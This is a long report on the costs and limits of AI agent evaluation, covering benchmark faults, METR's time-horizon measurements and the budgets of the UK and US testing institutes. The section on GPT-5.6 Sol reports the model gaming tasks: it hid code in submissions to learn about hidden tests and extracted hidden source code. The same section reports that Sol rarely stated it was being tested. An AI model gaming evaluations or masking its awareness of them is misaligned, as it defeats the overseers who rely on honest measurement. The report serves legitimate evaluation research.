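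The Hugging Face article estimates that running everything eight times would raise HAL's bill from $40,000 to about $320,000. That would be a poor way to make average scores more precise, but repeated runs are the only way to measure consistency, which is whether an agent that succeeds at a task today will succeed at it again tomorrow. In a well-known TAU-bench result, an agent's success rate could fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight runs. If every task had had a 60% chance of success, the agent would have passed less than 2% of them (0.6^8). It must have been dependable on some tasks and erratic on others, which can't be seen from its average score.

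In its 2025 paper, Princeton's group planned to update the leaderboard with new models for two years, but by April 2026 it had stopped adding them to work on reliability. None of the top-ranked agents on the website uses a model released in 2026. The group does not say that it made this choice for lack of money, but it evidently could not do both at once.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report the first results in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models on GAIA and part of TAU-bench, running each task five times. One of their measures of consistency takes the success rate p on each task, computes (2p − 1)², and averages the results. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and never the rest scores 1, while one that solves every task half the time scores 0, although both have an average success rate of 50%. Consistency was low for all the models,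 and overall reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, much less than accuracy. The study covers only two benchmarks with one scaffold each, so results may differ for other kinds of work.

Five runs are also few for measuring consistency. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each task should score 0, but with five runs its expected score is 0.2, because chance alone makes some tasks look consistent. With eight runs it would still be about 0.13. The five runs required more than 14,000 rollouts on 191 tasks, not counting those in which the researchers reworded the instructions or made tools fail on purpose. HAL's whole first round, on nine benchmarks, took 21,730 rollouts.

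### Faults in published benchmarks

More rollouts do not help if the tasks are broken. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of TAU-bench's 50 airline tasks, because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24. CORE-Bench's automatic grader had rejected correct answers, and manual grading raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on HAL's website by about 18 percentage points, or about eight of 45 tasks. Ndzomga cites a review of ten widely used agent benchmarks that found serious faults in seven. In some, an agent could pass without the skill being tested, and in others the grader accepted wrong results.

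The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in 2024 to repair the original SWE-bench. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a second review. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

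The 59.4% applies only to those hard problems and amounts to about 82 tasks. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16% of the full set would be faulty, and a model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%. Leading models could also reproduce details of some problems and their solutions from memory, a sign that they had seen them in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, another set of programming tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the older test "Flawed".

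SWE-bench Pro has the same problem. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation of it. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate panel, with five engineers on each task, put the number at 249. The best models had scored 80.3%. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of that score came from broken tasks, some of which accept incomplete solutions.

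These audits suggest that the field has spent too little on checking tests it relies on heavily. Developers advertised their models with SWE-bench Verified scores for 18 months before OpenAI published its audit, and OpenAI also tracks coding ability for its own safety policy. Public benchmarks are free to use, so each user has a reason to leave the checking to someone else. In this case OpenAI did it, though as a developer it has a stake in the scores. Its audits are detailed and include criticism of its own earlier work. A university group would have struggled to pay for the thousands of expert reviews involved.

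Checking tests for faults is also becoming cheaper, which lowers the budget needed for good tests. OpenAI says AI models can now find faults that were once too expensive to look for. Its AI-assisted review reached broadly the same result as the engineers, although people still made the final judgements.

### Falling prices, shared results and small grants

Rollouts are also getting cheaper. Anthropic's Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, scored 68.5% on GAIA for $562 at its high reasoning setting. Sonnet 4.5, released a month later, scored 74.5% with the same scaffold for $178. Cottier (2025) reports in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that the price of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task.

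But Cottier argues that this does not help with the newest abilities. Models can often do more when they use more computing on a task, so an ability is expensive when it first appears and then quickly becomes cheap. Suppose a new ability costs $1,000 per rollout, and an evaluator needs 1,000 rollouts to study it. The test would cost $1 million now and, a year later, about $111,000 at the slow rate of decline or about $1,100 at the fast one. By then many more people will be able to afford the ability, including those who would misuse it, so a warning is most useful now, while the test is still expensive.

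Cottier estimates that thorough and timely testing costs "perhaps on the order of millions of dollars per year", but gives no breakdown and cautions that prices may not keep falling as fast. His argument holds despite this uncertainty, because it requires only a period when the ability is new and expensive. Most university groups could not afford millions of dollars a year, while a large developer would find it a minor expense, so the problem is mainly who will pay.

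Groups could save money by sharing results. According to the Hugging Face article, developers, academics, auditors and journalists often pay separately for nearly the same runs, then publish a single score that nobody else can build on. The EvalEval Coalition's Every Eval Ever project offers a common format for results, along with tools to convert existing logs. Ndzomga's study reused results that HAL and another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, had published for every agent and task. Ndzomga asks all benchmark operators to publish such data in one simple file.

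The article claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than all methods of shortening tests combined, but it gives no calculation. The claim looks doubtful for agent benchmarks, because using each result twice would halve the bill, and Ndzomga's filter saves about as much. Sharing results works better for tests that are hard to shorten, such as PaperBench. It can't help with a model that nobody has tested yet, and public logs may reveal the answers, so HAL encrypts its logs.

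Small grants can pay for new tests. In *The Art & Science of Benchmarking Agents*, an invited talk at the 2026 ICLR conference, Sala describes a $3 million programme called Open Benchmarks Grants, whose partners include Hugging Face and Prime Intellect. At $200 to $2,000 a task, that would buy 1,500 to 15,000 tasks. Even 1,500 would be enough for dozens of benchmarks the size of HAL's smaller ones. But Sala wants better benchmarks partly to advance new capabilities, so some of the $3 million may end up supporting capability work.

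## METR: a nonprofit evaluator whose tasks became too easy

HAL relied on tasks that other groups had published. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, builds many of its own tasks, keeps some of them private and pays skilled people to do them for comparison. Even so, these tasks became too easy for the best models in 2026. METR has offices in Berkeley, California, and studies whether the developers of advanced agents are on track to lose control of them. Its best-known work is a chart of the time horizons of successive models.

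### How METR computes a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The tasks covered only software and research work, and took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

For most tasks, METR first times its contractors, who generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so two attempts of 4 and 9 hours give √(4 × 9) = 6 hours. Failed attempts don't count towards this average, but they still cost money.

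An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to relate the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. One way to write such a curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b),

where t is the human time for a task, H is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance of success is one half. If H is 2 hours and b is 1, the agent should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 30 minutes.

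The time horizon measures how hard a task is for people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people do. Among tasks as long as an agent's 50% horizon, its chance of success varies from task to task. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do an employee's daily work. METR's contractors start each task without background knowledge, as a new hire would, so an experienced employee might finish much sooner. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole. Time horizons in other fields have grown at similar rates, but from very different levels.

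The essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that projections from METR's chart greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. It cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that agents completed inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than those projections implied. If the essay is right, evaluators have more time to prepare than the chart suggests. Their tests would still be expensive, because people usually have to grade realistic tasks that have no clear answer.

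### How the tasks ran out

By autumn 2025, leading models could complete many of METR's tasks, and METR was building longer ones. In January 2026 it released an enlarged set, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks, up from 170. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 (16%), compared with 6 of the earlier 14 (43%). Only 5 of the 228 tasks reached 16 hours.

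The new tasks made the estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The new tasks also changed the results for older models. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The models themselves had not changed, so the differences came mostly from the choice of tasks and from chance.

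The larger set was adequate for only a few weeks. In its progress report for December to February, METR already called it "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could do most of the tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by early March she thought this was far too low. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

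The uncertainty grows because finding the midpoint of the curve requires tasks that a model often fails. Suppose the only evidence were five 16-hour tasks, with b fixed at 1. A model that solved three of them would have a time horizon of 24 hours, and one that solved four would have a horizon of 64 hours. METR's estimate uses all the tasks, so a single result changes it less. But short tasks that a model nearly always passes give little information about where it starts to fail.

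METR's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* mentioned plans for a successor, Time Horizon 2.0, which METR expected to run on models over the next 6 to 18 months. If horizons double every four months, they grow about 23-fold in 18 months. Engineers therefore have to build tasks for models much more capable than any available for testing those tasks.

METR published an update in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in their title that *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Some abilities were still improving exponentially,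 but models remained weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding.

### What longer human baselines would cost

The cost of timing people grows with the length of the task. If experts charge $100 an hour and three of them complete each task, a 40-hour task would cost 3 × 40 × $100 = $12,000. Fifty such tasks would cost $600,000, not counting the cost of building the environments. If half of all attempts failed after the full 40 hours, the total would double.

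On the January task set, the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, a little over four months. If it doubles every four months, tasks would have to be eight times as long after a year to be as difficult for new models. The table applies this rate to the assumed prices.

| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time per task | 40 hours | 320 hours | 2,560 hours |
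| Working weeks per attempt | 1 | 8 | 64 |
| Cost of timing one task | $12,000 | $96,000 | $768,000 |
| Cost of timing 50 tasks | $600,000 | $4.8 million | $38.4 million |

A well-funded evaluator could pay the bill after one year. After two years, money would no longer be enough, because each person would need 64 weeks to finish, and the time horizon would double almost four more times during those weeks. Hiring more people would not shorten the wait, since METR deliberately chooses tasks that a team can't easily split into independent parts.

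People may also become less willing to work without AI. In a separate experiment, METR tried to measure how much AI tools speed up software developers. It reported in early 2026 that some developers had declined to take part, or had kept certain work out of the study, because they expected AI to make that work faster. Contractors who do long timed tasks may also object to working without AI, in which case $100 an hour could be too low.

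Asking experts to estimate how long a task takes a person is much cheaper, and the errors don't always matter. If every estimate were twice too high, the time horizon would also be twice too high, but its growth rate would stay the same. The growth rate would be wrong if experts overestimated or underestimated long tasks by a larger factor than short ones. To check for this, METR would have to time people on some of the long tasks.

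### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. METR counts an agent as cheating when it exploits a bug in the environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the agent hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

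The time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

All three estimates come from the same rollouts, but the highest is about 24 times the lowest. That gap equals about 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months. METR did not consider any of the estimates robust.

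Finding the cheating takes skilled staff. One evaluation involves about 1,000 rollouts, and METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious ones. Several people then review the flagged logs and decide whether to change the scores. They need enough expertise to tell a clever solution from a forbidden one on tasks that could take a specialist days. The evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, including repairs to broken tasks and restarts.

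However, better reading of the logs would not have settled Sol's time horizon. A reader can sometimes tell from a log that an agent cheated, but not whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure may therefore underestimate the agent, while counting it as a success probably overestimates it. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. Engineers would have to fix each flaw that allowed cheating and run the task again, and the agent might then find another flaw.

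The logs may also become less informative. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw reasoning, the text it produces while working on a problem. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Apollo Research, which also tested the model, found that Sol stated far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without writing it down.

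METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Because its own measurement had failed, it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, Sol's developer.

### Tests that don't need timed people

METR has tried several tests that avoid timing people on long tasks. One is MirrorCode, which it funded and developed with Epoch AI. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs range from basic system utilities to tools for biology. The agent's version must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the agent never sees. The original program supplies the correct answers, so scoring is automatic even when the work would take a person weeks.

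Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251, according to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*. The best AI-written versions passed all but one of 2,001 tests. A single attempt at one of the largest tasks lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI's leaderboard uses 15 programs in two programming languages each and allows three attempts at every task, so each model makes 90 attempts. At $251 each, they would cost about $22,600, more than half the price of HAL's entire first round. The Decoder reported that Opus 4.7 led with 56% and that every model failed the most complex tasks, so MirrorCode was still hard enough to distinguish between models.

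MirrorCode has no measured human times. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild gotree. The upper figure is 8.5 times the lower one, which is about three doublings, or about a year of progress at the recent rate. The benchmark also tests only one kind of programming, in which the goal is unusually clear.

Models may have seen the original programs in training, because the code is public. Epoch AI checked for signs that models had memorised the code. Agents rebuilt several programs for which there were no such signs and failed on some for which there were, so memorisation probably doesn't explain most of the results, though Epoch AI can't rule out some effect. Developers can also train on 22 of the 25 tasks directly, because Epoch AI has published those programs.

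Open-ended challenges cover work that is harder to score. METR gave agents eight such challenges for its risk assessment of four AI companies in early 2026, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. It combined the results with benchmarks and information from the companies. Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

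Challenges like these come closer to what a dangerous agent would have to do, but they give less precise results. Even if experts could grade all eight as pass or fail, a success rate of 50% would have a standard error of about 18 percentage points. Different experts may also grade the same work differently, which makes it hard to compare a new model with one from the previous year.

In one challenge from the November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, a skill that could ease the shortage of evaluators. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another challenge, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, the first author of the HAL paper, welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work was needed. OpenAI has found AI useful for spotting faults in existing benchmarks, so AI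 may save time on checking tests before it can help invent them.

Evaluators can also study how AI affects research inside a company. METR did this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check the assessment's conclusion the way they can check a public benchmark.

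### Money, staff and pay

METR's funding has grown quickly. In October 2024, the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to fund large efforts, raised about $38 million for joint work by METR and the research institute RAND. About $17 million of this was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*. In late 2025, METR said that its three main areas of work could each use about $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million in total. By August 2026, it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, nearly five times that total. Donors may pay such commitments over several years, so the $71 million is not an annual budget.

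METR's funding comes mainly from foundations and individual donors, along with the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free computing from them in the form of tokens. It therefore uses more resources than its income shows, and it depends on those companies for some of them.

The $71 million promised to METR is small next to what developers spend. Anthropic's computing bill for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 was at least $5.93 billion, or about $33 million a day. The $71 million would have paid that bill for just over two days. This compares promised donations with a computing bill, so it gives only a sense of scale.

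METR's website names at least 32 staff, 25 technical and 7 in operations, not counting leaders and policy staff. In the advertisement for someone to run evaluations, METR offered $286,000 to $503,000 a year. If each technical employee costs the middle of that range plus an assumed 50% for overheads, or about $592,000 a year, the $71 million would pay for about 120 person-years of work. That is enough to employ 50 technical staff, twice the number listed, for more than two years.

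METR competes with AI developers for engineers who can find faults in unfamiliar systems and read logs closely. Developers can offer shares, which a nonprofit can't, and Anthropic's have been on the stock market since autumn 2026. METR has still recruited well. The economist Tom Cunningham joined from OpenAI in 2025, and in mid-2026 METR credited its donors' support for new hires from leading PhD programmes. METR also gave full-time jobs to some of its best infrastructure contractors. Jean-Stanislas Denain, who interviewed sellers of training environments for Epoch AI's newsletter, is now on the technical staff. Recruiting from other research groups in the field doesn't increase the total supply of expertise.

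Funding has also helped METR build software for running evaluations. METR open-sourced Hawk, its platform for running many evaluations in the cloud, and at least one government unit uses it. With Hawk, other evaluators can avoid some of the engineering work that HAL's team had to do.

There is less evidence that METR can test more models. In mid-August 2026 it still had not published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, and it said its capacity was limited. METR's *Featured Research* lists nine evaluations of new models or groups of models in 2025, but only two from January to September 2026. This is partly because METR moved staff to larger projects, including its assessment of the four companies. Much of the new money had also arrived too recently to have its full effect. But METR wrote in the job advertisement that its evaluations did not yet have the "scale, reliability,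 and speed" for a fixed role in regulation.

More staff would help METR test more models, but developers decide how long it can test a model before release. METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, and used five difficult tasks. The leaderboard's rules allow up to seven days for a single attempt at a MirrorCode task, so if the environment had broken near the end of an attempt, METR would have had little time to repeat it.

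## The UK and US government institutes: budgets, mandates and test facilities

METR chooses its own questions, but it depends on donations and on the access developers grant. Governments can fund testing from taxes and give testers classified information. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test leading models, though AISI has five to eight times as much money. Neither can compel a developer to hand over a model.

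### The British budget

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) planned to give AISI £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the following four years. DSIT says in a footnote that the money is meant "to maintain current operations". It treats these figures as a guide and can move money between years and programmes.

The drop from £66 million to £60 million is a 9% cut. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26. Over the same four years, DSIT plans a total research budget of £58.5 billion, with spending rising faster than inflation. AISI's share of that total is about 0.4%.

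The plan had apparently changed little by November 2026. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) put CAISI's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British budget. That implies about $80 million for AISI, which matches £60 million at $1.33 to the pound. Some of AISI's money goes to outside groups such as METR, so adding AISI's budget to METR's would count part of it twice.

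AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director used to be a chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency. These connections probably help the institute's findings reach other parts of government.

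### Scores that rise with computing

AISI has studied how much an agent's score depends on how long the agent may work. Its *More compute, more capability* tested leading models on tasks in cybersecurity, programming, mathematics, academic subjects and healthcare, and recorded how many tasks each agent had solved as its token budget grew.

The share of tasks an agent solves can't fall as the token limit per task rises, because a task solved within 1 million tokens is also solved within 10 million. If the share is still rising when the evaluator stops the test, the score is only a lower bound on what the agent could do with more tokens. A long stretch without improvement is better evidence of a limit, though only for the scaffold used in the test.

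About 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks needed at least 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million. The latest models scored even higher with more than 100 million. On programming benchmarks, raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25%. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model's score levelled off within the usual token limit. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

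Agents need more tokens for longer tasks. AISI compared the time a human needs for each task with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it, using 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The number of tokens grew roughly in proportion to t^a, where t is the human time and a is between 0.7 and 1.0, so a 40-hour task would need 13 to 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. AISI's rule of thumb is steeper, with millions of tokens for an hour's work and billions for a week's, so the cost of week-long tests is still uncertain.

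A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these matter most for a leading model's time horizon. The best models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated that cyber horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, or grew about sixfold in a year. If the trend were 60% steeper, they would double every 2.9 months and grow about 17-fold in a year. The comparison is rough because the earlier estimate covers a longer period, but it shows how an evaluator with little computing power could underestimate both current ability and the speed of change.

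Running each of the 78 cyber tasks ten times with a budget of 50 million tokens could use up to 39 billion tokens. At an assumed average price of $1 per million, that would cost $39,000, about as much as the whole first round of Princeton's leaderboard. At $15 per million, it would cost $585,000. The actual cost would be lower because agents stop using tokens once they solve a task. A university group would struggle to pay for one such test, though AISI could pay for dozens a year.

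AISI is trying to find the smallest budget that still gives a reliable answer, and to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. It does not yet know how well such predictions will work. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, so older models' results don't reliably predict how newer models will do on individual tasks.

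### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI also runs cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for agents to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The range tests whether an agent can combine skills that AISI's narrow tasks mostly test separately, and whether it can keep working for a long time. Models have completed the attack only when AISI allowed them at least 30 million tokens.

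Long attacks need so much computing because agents have to retry failed steps. If an agent had a 90% chance of success at each step and could not retry, it would complete all 32 steps only about 3% of the time (0.9^32). If it could retry each failed step once, its chance of success at each step would rise to 99%, and its chance of completing the attack to about 72%. Retries use tokens, so a small token budget hurts an agent's results much more on a long attack than on a short task.

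At $1 to $15 per million tokens, an attempt that uses 30 million tokens would cost $30 to $450. Building and maintaining the simulated network probably costs far more. Success in a simulation is only partial evidence that an agent would succeed on a real network. A company's security staff might notice repeated failures and block the attacker, so an agent that relies on many retries could do worse against a defended target.

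### The price of unpublished vulnerabilities

Many leading models now score highly on routine cyber tests. Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that his company had been asked to make a harder version of a popular benchmark. Models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws, known as zero-days. Canal said he would have to buy information about these flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each. Competition from other buyers, including the Russian and North Korean governments, pushes up the price.

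Thirty flaws would cost $1.5 million to $3 million before any engineer had built a task. That is about 2% to 4% of AISI's annual budget, or 10% to 20% of the roughly $15 million CAISI had in 2026. The tasks also might not stay useful for long. Once the evaluator reports a flaw, the software's maker can fix and publish it, and the task no longer tests the ability to find something new, but keeping the flaw secret leaves everyone who uses the software exposed.

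One developer told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would avoid having to buy them, but it could put other people's systems at risk, and the evaluator would have no reference solution to prove that a task could be solved. A government institute might be able to get unpublished flaws from its country's intelligence agencies, which a private evaluator usually can't do.

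Testers also face limits on access that more money would not remove. Some told Axios that they now had days instead of weeks with a model before release. They often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage cap. A test that uses 39 billion tokens would have to run continuously at about 2.7 million tokens a minute to finish in ten days. With a cap of 1 million a minute, it would take 27 days. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributes these problems to the fact that developers grant access voluntarily, which gives testers a reason to stay on good terms with them.

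### How much money the US center has

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, then renamed it CAISI in 2025 and gave it a stronger focus on national security. By November 2026 its name had changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though its budget papers use the older name.

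Published figures for the US institute's budget range from $10 million to $28 million. Congress allowed "up to $10,000,000" for 2026, in addition to other AI work at NIST, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, gets $15 million because it also counts $5 million a year from a $10 million government technology fund loan spread over two years.

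The administration's request for 2027 would raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) puts the request at $27 million. The committee seems to have left out $0.947 million of "adjustments" to NIST's AI budget, which bring the total to 11.0 + 16.053 + 0.947 = $28.0 million.

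| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Money from Congress for 2026 |
| $11.0 million | Starting point for the 2027 request |
| About $15 million | The $10 million plus half of the two-year loan |
| $27 million | The 2027 request without adjustments |
| $28.0 million | The 2027 request with adjustments |

Congress had not set final funding for 2027 by mid-November 2026, although the financial year had begun in October. The House Appropriations Committee had approved its bill in May, but the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) still had only a draft on 12 November. The House bill would cut the NIST laboratory funds that include CAISI's money to $725.4 million, about 14% below 2026, so any growth at CAISI would leave less money for other NIST work.

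### The center's tasks and what they would cost

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI a long list of tasks. IFP sorted them into four groups and estimated what a fully equipped center would need each year to carry them out.

| Task | Estimated annual cost |
|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
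| Monitor AI progress and run evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Share findings, shape international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million |
| Leadership, support staff, overheads, contracts and computing | about $32 million |
| Total | up to $84 million |

The evaluations would cover, among other things, hidden backdoors in foreign models and whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. IFP sets computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or about $5.7 million a year. It also describes a limited $26 million center that could run basic evaluations and write baseline standards but would have to leave out many secondary tasks. The administration's 2027 request is close to this smaller version.

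IFP based its estimates on conversations with evaluation organisations and on staffing at similar bodies. It has campaigned for more money and signed a letter from the advocacy group ARI (2026) asking Congress to increase funding for NIST and CAISI. IFP assumes that a set of tests will last "many years" before it needs major updates, so that the engineers can move on to other work. This looks too optimistic, because METR's enlarged task set was nearly saturated within weeks. If government tests become outdated at anything like that speed, most of the $24.6 million will be a permanent cost, and CAISI may need more.

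IFP also calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year on CAISI if it devoted the same share of government spending to it as the UK does to its own institute. This figure is a poor guide to what CAISI needs, because the two institutes test many of the same models and a test doesn't cost more in a country with a larger government.

Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million in an amendment he later withdrew. He acknowledged that nobody could yet say exactly how much the center needed. According to Transformer, a procedural rule also prevented the committee from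 going above $20 million.

The House Science Committee gave CAISI the additional task of assessing trends in AI research that AI systems carry out autonomously. The bill also limits how many "critical technical experts" CAISI may hire, and Obernolte withdrew his proposal to lift that limit. If the bill became law in this form, CAISI could be unable to hire more experts even if it had enough money for them.

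Pay is another obstacle. IFP's model assumes that each technical employee earns $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale, and costs about $350,000 in total. METR offered at least $286,000 for someone to run its evaluations. NIST can pay some senior experts more than the ordinary scale allows, but Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that recruiting testers was especially difficult because they could easily earn more in companies. FedScoop reports in *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* that he wants experts to come for limited "tours of duty" and agrees that CAISI would benefit from more resources.

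### Publication and influence

About $5 million of the increase requested for 2027 was for researching leading models and publishing the results. But in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer. In a letter of 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the center publish as much as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He pointed out that its earlier reports had revealed security weaknesses in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which helped American companies decide which models to avoid.

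There is a reasonable argument for keeping some results secret, because a detailed report on how well a model attacks computers could help criminals choose a model and could reveal what intelligence agencies know. An executive order of 2 June directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency to create a classified test of cyber ability. The NSA's director decides when to share the test's results with developers and researchers. CAISI could still publish its methods or its findings on less sensitive subjects, but according to Associated Press, in November it had still not resumed publishing its research.

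CAISI also played only a small part in the government's main decisions about AI releases in 2026. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI had apparently tested one of the Anthropic models days before the model went offline, and CAISI's director had received a briefing on its abilities. Transformer found little sign that these tests affected the outcome, and attributes the outcome to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds evaluation work, so the outlet may be inclined to favour a stronger CAISI, but its account is fairly specific about which officials were involved.

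The center's leadership has been unstable too. In April the White House removed the center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since been acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could influence the findings, while others hope for more attention and money. Being close to the president may make it easier for the center to get funds but harder to publish unwelcome results.

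### The two institutes compared

| | UK institute (AISI) | US center (CAISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £60 million planned for 2026/27 | Up to $10 million from Congress for 2026, or about $15 million with the loan |
| Staff | More than three times the US number | Less than a third of the UK number |
| Power to demand a model or stop its release | None | None |
| Publication | Publishes methods and results | Stopped publishing assessments in June 2026 |
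| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers |

Transformer says that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, while the Associated Press says it has about eight times as much. Transformer's figure is consistent with AISI's 2025/26 budget of £66 million and a CAISI total of $15 million, including the loan. The Associated Press apparently compared £60 million with the $10 million from Congress.

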